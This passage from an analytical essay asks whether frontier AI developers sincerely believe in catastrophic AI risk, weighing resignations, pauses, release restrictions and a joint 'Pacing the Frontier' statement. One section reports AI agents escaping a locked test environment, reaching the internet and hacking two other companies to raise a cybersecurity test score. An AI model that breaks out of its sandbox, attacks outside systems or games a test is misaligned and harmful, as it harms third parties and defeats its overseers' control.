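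Even so, their result doesn't rule out bad incentives. They point out that badly designed incentives can distort what people believe, and that their tests can't show why the managers failed to see the crash.

#### An AI version of the study

A similar study of AI might compare people who train frontier models with software engineers of the same age and income at other companies. It would be harder to interpret, because a banker who expects a housing crash can rent instead of buying, but someone who expects a global AI catastrophe can't avoid it by moving.

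Retirement savings are a weak test of whether someone sincerely believes that AI could cause human extinction. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, but a 10 percent chance that nobody lives to retirement makes each dollar of savings worth only about 10 percent less. Someone who believed in that risk might hardly change their savings. They might also save less because they expected AI to make everyone rich. Sales of company shares would be no better as a test, because extinction would make both the shares and the money from selling them worthless.

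The study should therefore look at dangers that people can avoid. It could check whether the people who build AI agents give those agents access to their own e-mail and bank accounts, and whether they protect their savings against cyberattacks more carefully than other engineers do. If they became more careful only after a widely reported accident, that would suggest they hadn't fully believed in the danger before it. Private messages could help too. Tobacco companies admitted dangers in private that they denied in public, whereas AI executives admit the danger in public, so investigators would check whether they sound equally worried in private.

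For now, the most visible private choices are about jobs. Coxon spent about three years training models, moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious than OpenAI, and then decided that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some key employees who had stayed at the company publicly agreed that the industry may be heading for disaster.

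Those employees might look like developer (a), since they say they see the danger and keep working. But someone could also stay for good reasons, if they think a less careful person would replace them. A resignation is good evidence that a person believes in the danger, but it is hard to infer disbelief from a decision to stay.

### Do developers change course when they learn of a danger?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They then hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

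This is roughly how developer (b) would react. OpenAI had believed that its test environment was secure, found out that it wasn't, and stopped. Altman's choice of word also supports the idea that people can state a danger without feeling it. He had signed the statement about extinction three years earlier, but only an actual break-in affected him this way.

A selfish company might well have paused too, because it would have had good commercial reasons to fix its security before doing anything else. OpenAI's agents had just attacked other businesses, which could sue, and its customers might have wondered whether they would be attacked next.

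The pause is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI is public-spirited or selfish. As a rough calculation, suppose we start out thinking the two are equally likely, and that a public-spirited company would pause after such a breach 95 percent of the time and a selfish one 70 percent of the time. Seeing a pause then raises the chance that OpenAI is public-spirited from 50 to only 58 percent. A long pause that let a rival take the lead would be much stronger evidence. If half of public-spirited companies would accept that, but only one in twenty selfish ones, seeing it would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent.

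Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is somewhat better evidence, because the company acted before anybody was hurt. Axios reports that the model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. On June 9, nine weeks after revealing what Mythos could do, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

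So Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales because of what it learned from its tests. People who blame ignorance hope tests will have this effect. But Anthropic also had selfish reasons for restraint. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably much stricter regulation.

Ng would add that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic therefore had a genuine danger to respond to, even if the publicity was also welcome.

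In these two cases, OpenAI paused its training and Anthropic restricted a release, but both companies kept building more capable models. They may have found adequate remedies, or they may change course only when it requires little sacrifice. To tell which, we would need to see how a developer responds when it discovers a danger that mostly threatens outsiders, that nobody else knows about, and that would take a large sacrifice to avoid. But outsiders are unlikely to hear about such a case unless the developer behaves well or an employee speaks up.

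### Do developers go on because their rivals do?

A developer that fears both its rivals and the danger may want a common limit on speed, while one that underestimates the danger has no reason to want one. Volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to match a reckless opponent even when they could see the odds, and frontier developers say they are in a similar position.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as we would expect from a company that thinks it would lose too much by stopping alone. Its later restriction of Mythos shows that it would still delay a release, but it no longer promised to stop development even if its competitors continued. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain why it dropped the commitments, since Amodei had warned a month earlier that the danger was growing. But a company might also drop such a promise for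 reasons other than competition, such as finding that its thresholds were hard to measure.

In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 28 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to create the technical tools and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies.

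The signers said competition kept them from slowing down on their own. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". This is hard to reconcile with the view that developers race only because they don't see the danger.

In September the heads of the companies joined in. Pachocki had already written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan 2026). On September 12, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs another frontier developer, wrote that "Dario is right".

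#### Three ways to read the statements

A selfish developer that knows the danger would make these statements sincerely. The companies in Gan's model care only about their own profits, and they too would slow down if they could bind one another to do the same.

A developer that cares about everybody might say the same thing. Suppose it expects a careless rival to build a system with a 10 percent chance of disaster, but believes it can finish first with a system that has a 5 percent chance. Racing would then cut society's expected loss from 100 to 50. This developer would race now but would gladly accept a rule that slowed everyone down.

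A developer with good motives may still be overconfident about how careful it is. If two developers each believe they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong. Coxon's change of mind about Anthropic shows how an insider can come to doubt this kind of belief. Some of what looks like a competition problem may therefore come from developers misjudging themselves.

The companies may simply want publicity or protection from competitors. A limit at the frontier could preserve the current leaders' advantage. The July statement also committed its signers to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it didn't call for a stop or a pause. A company can also safely ask for a limit it doesn't expect the government to impose. When reporters asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down,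 he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen.

The list of signatures is some evidence against the publicity theory. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signers got no personal attention for signing. It seems unlikely that hundreds of employees signed anonymously as part of a marketing plan, though they did make the total look more impressive.

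The executives' motives are less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and warnings about the power of their products could attract investors or frighten them. Anthropic filed to go public in October. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI said it was putting off its sale beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. The delay could be a sacrifice, but companies also delay share sales for ordinary financial reasons.

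#### What the companies did next

The companies kept some of the promises that didn't require them to slow down. Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and laptops, whether or not anyone else did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. In November METR published the study it did inside Anthropic. Six companies signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on pace.

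Anthropic and Google did not visibly slow down. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, less than two months after Amodei's essay, and METR had found that the company's progress was speeding up. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

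This is weaker evidence against the developers than it seems. They had probably done much of the work on the autumn's models before September, so a real slowdown might not show in their releases until 2027. A company could also slow its most dangerous research, such as using AI to automate the design of better AI, while continuing to release products. But nobody has visibly slowed down in ten weeks, so the statements should carry less weight than they did in September.

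The lack of a slowdown fits two kinds of race from the earlier examples. If each developer does better by building whatever the others do, promises are useless and somebody has to enforce a limit. If each would hold back once it could trust the others to do so, a reliable way to check that they were holding back would be enough. Axios calls the real situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is the first kind and would need enforcement. Altman seemed to see more room for voluntary action, since he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety.

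In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked frontier developers to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing their work, without waiting for federal action.

The evaluators inside the companies could make such an agreement much more informative if they could see and report whether each developer was devoting less computing power to making its models more capable. If a developer slowed down once it could confirm that its rivals had, that would show that distrust had been driving the race. If every developer could check on the others and none slowed down, the case for an enforced limit would be much stronger. If one slowed down alone after its evaluators convinced it that the danger was greater than it had thought, that would be the best evidence yet for Barnett's view.
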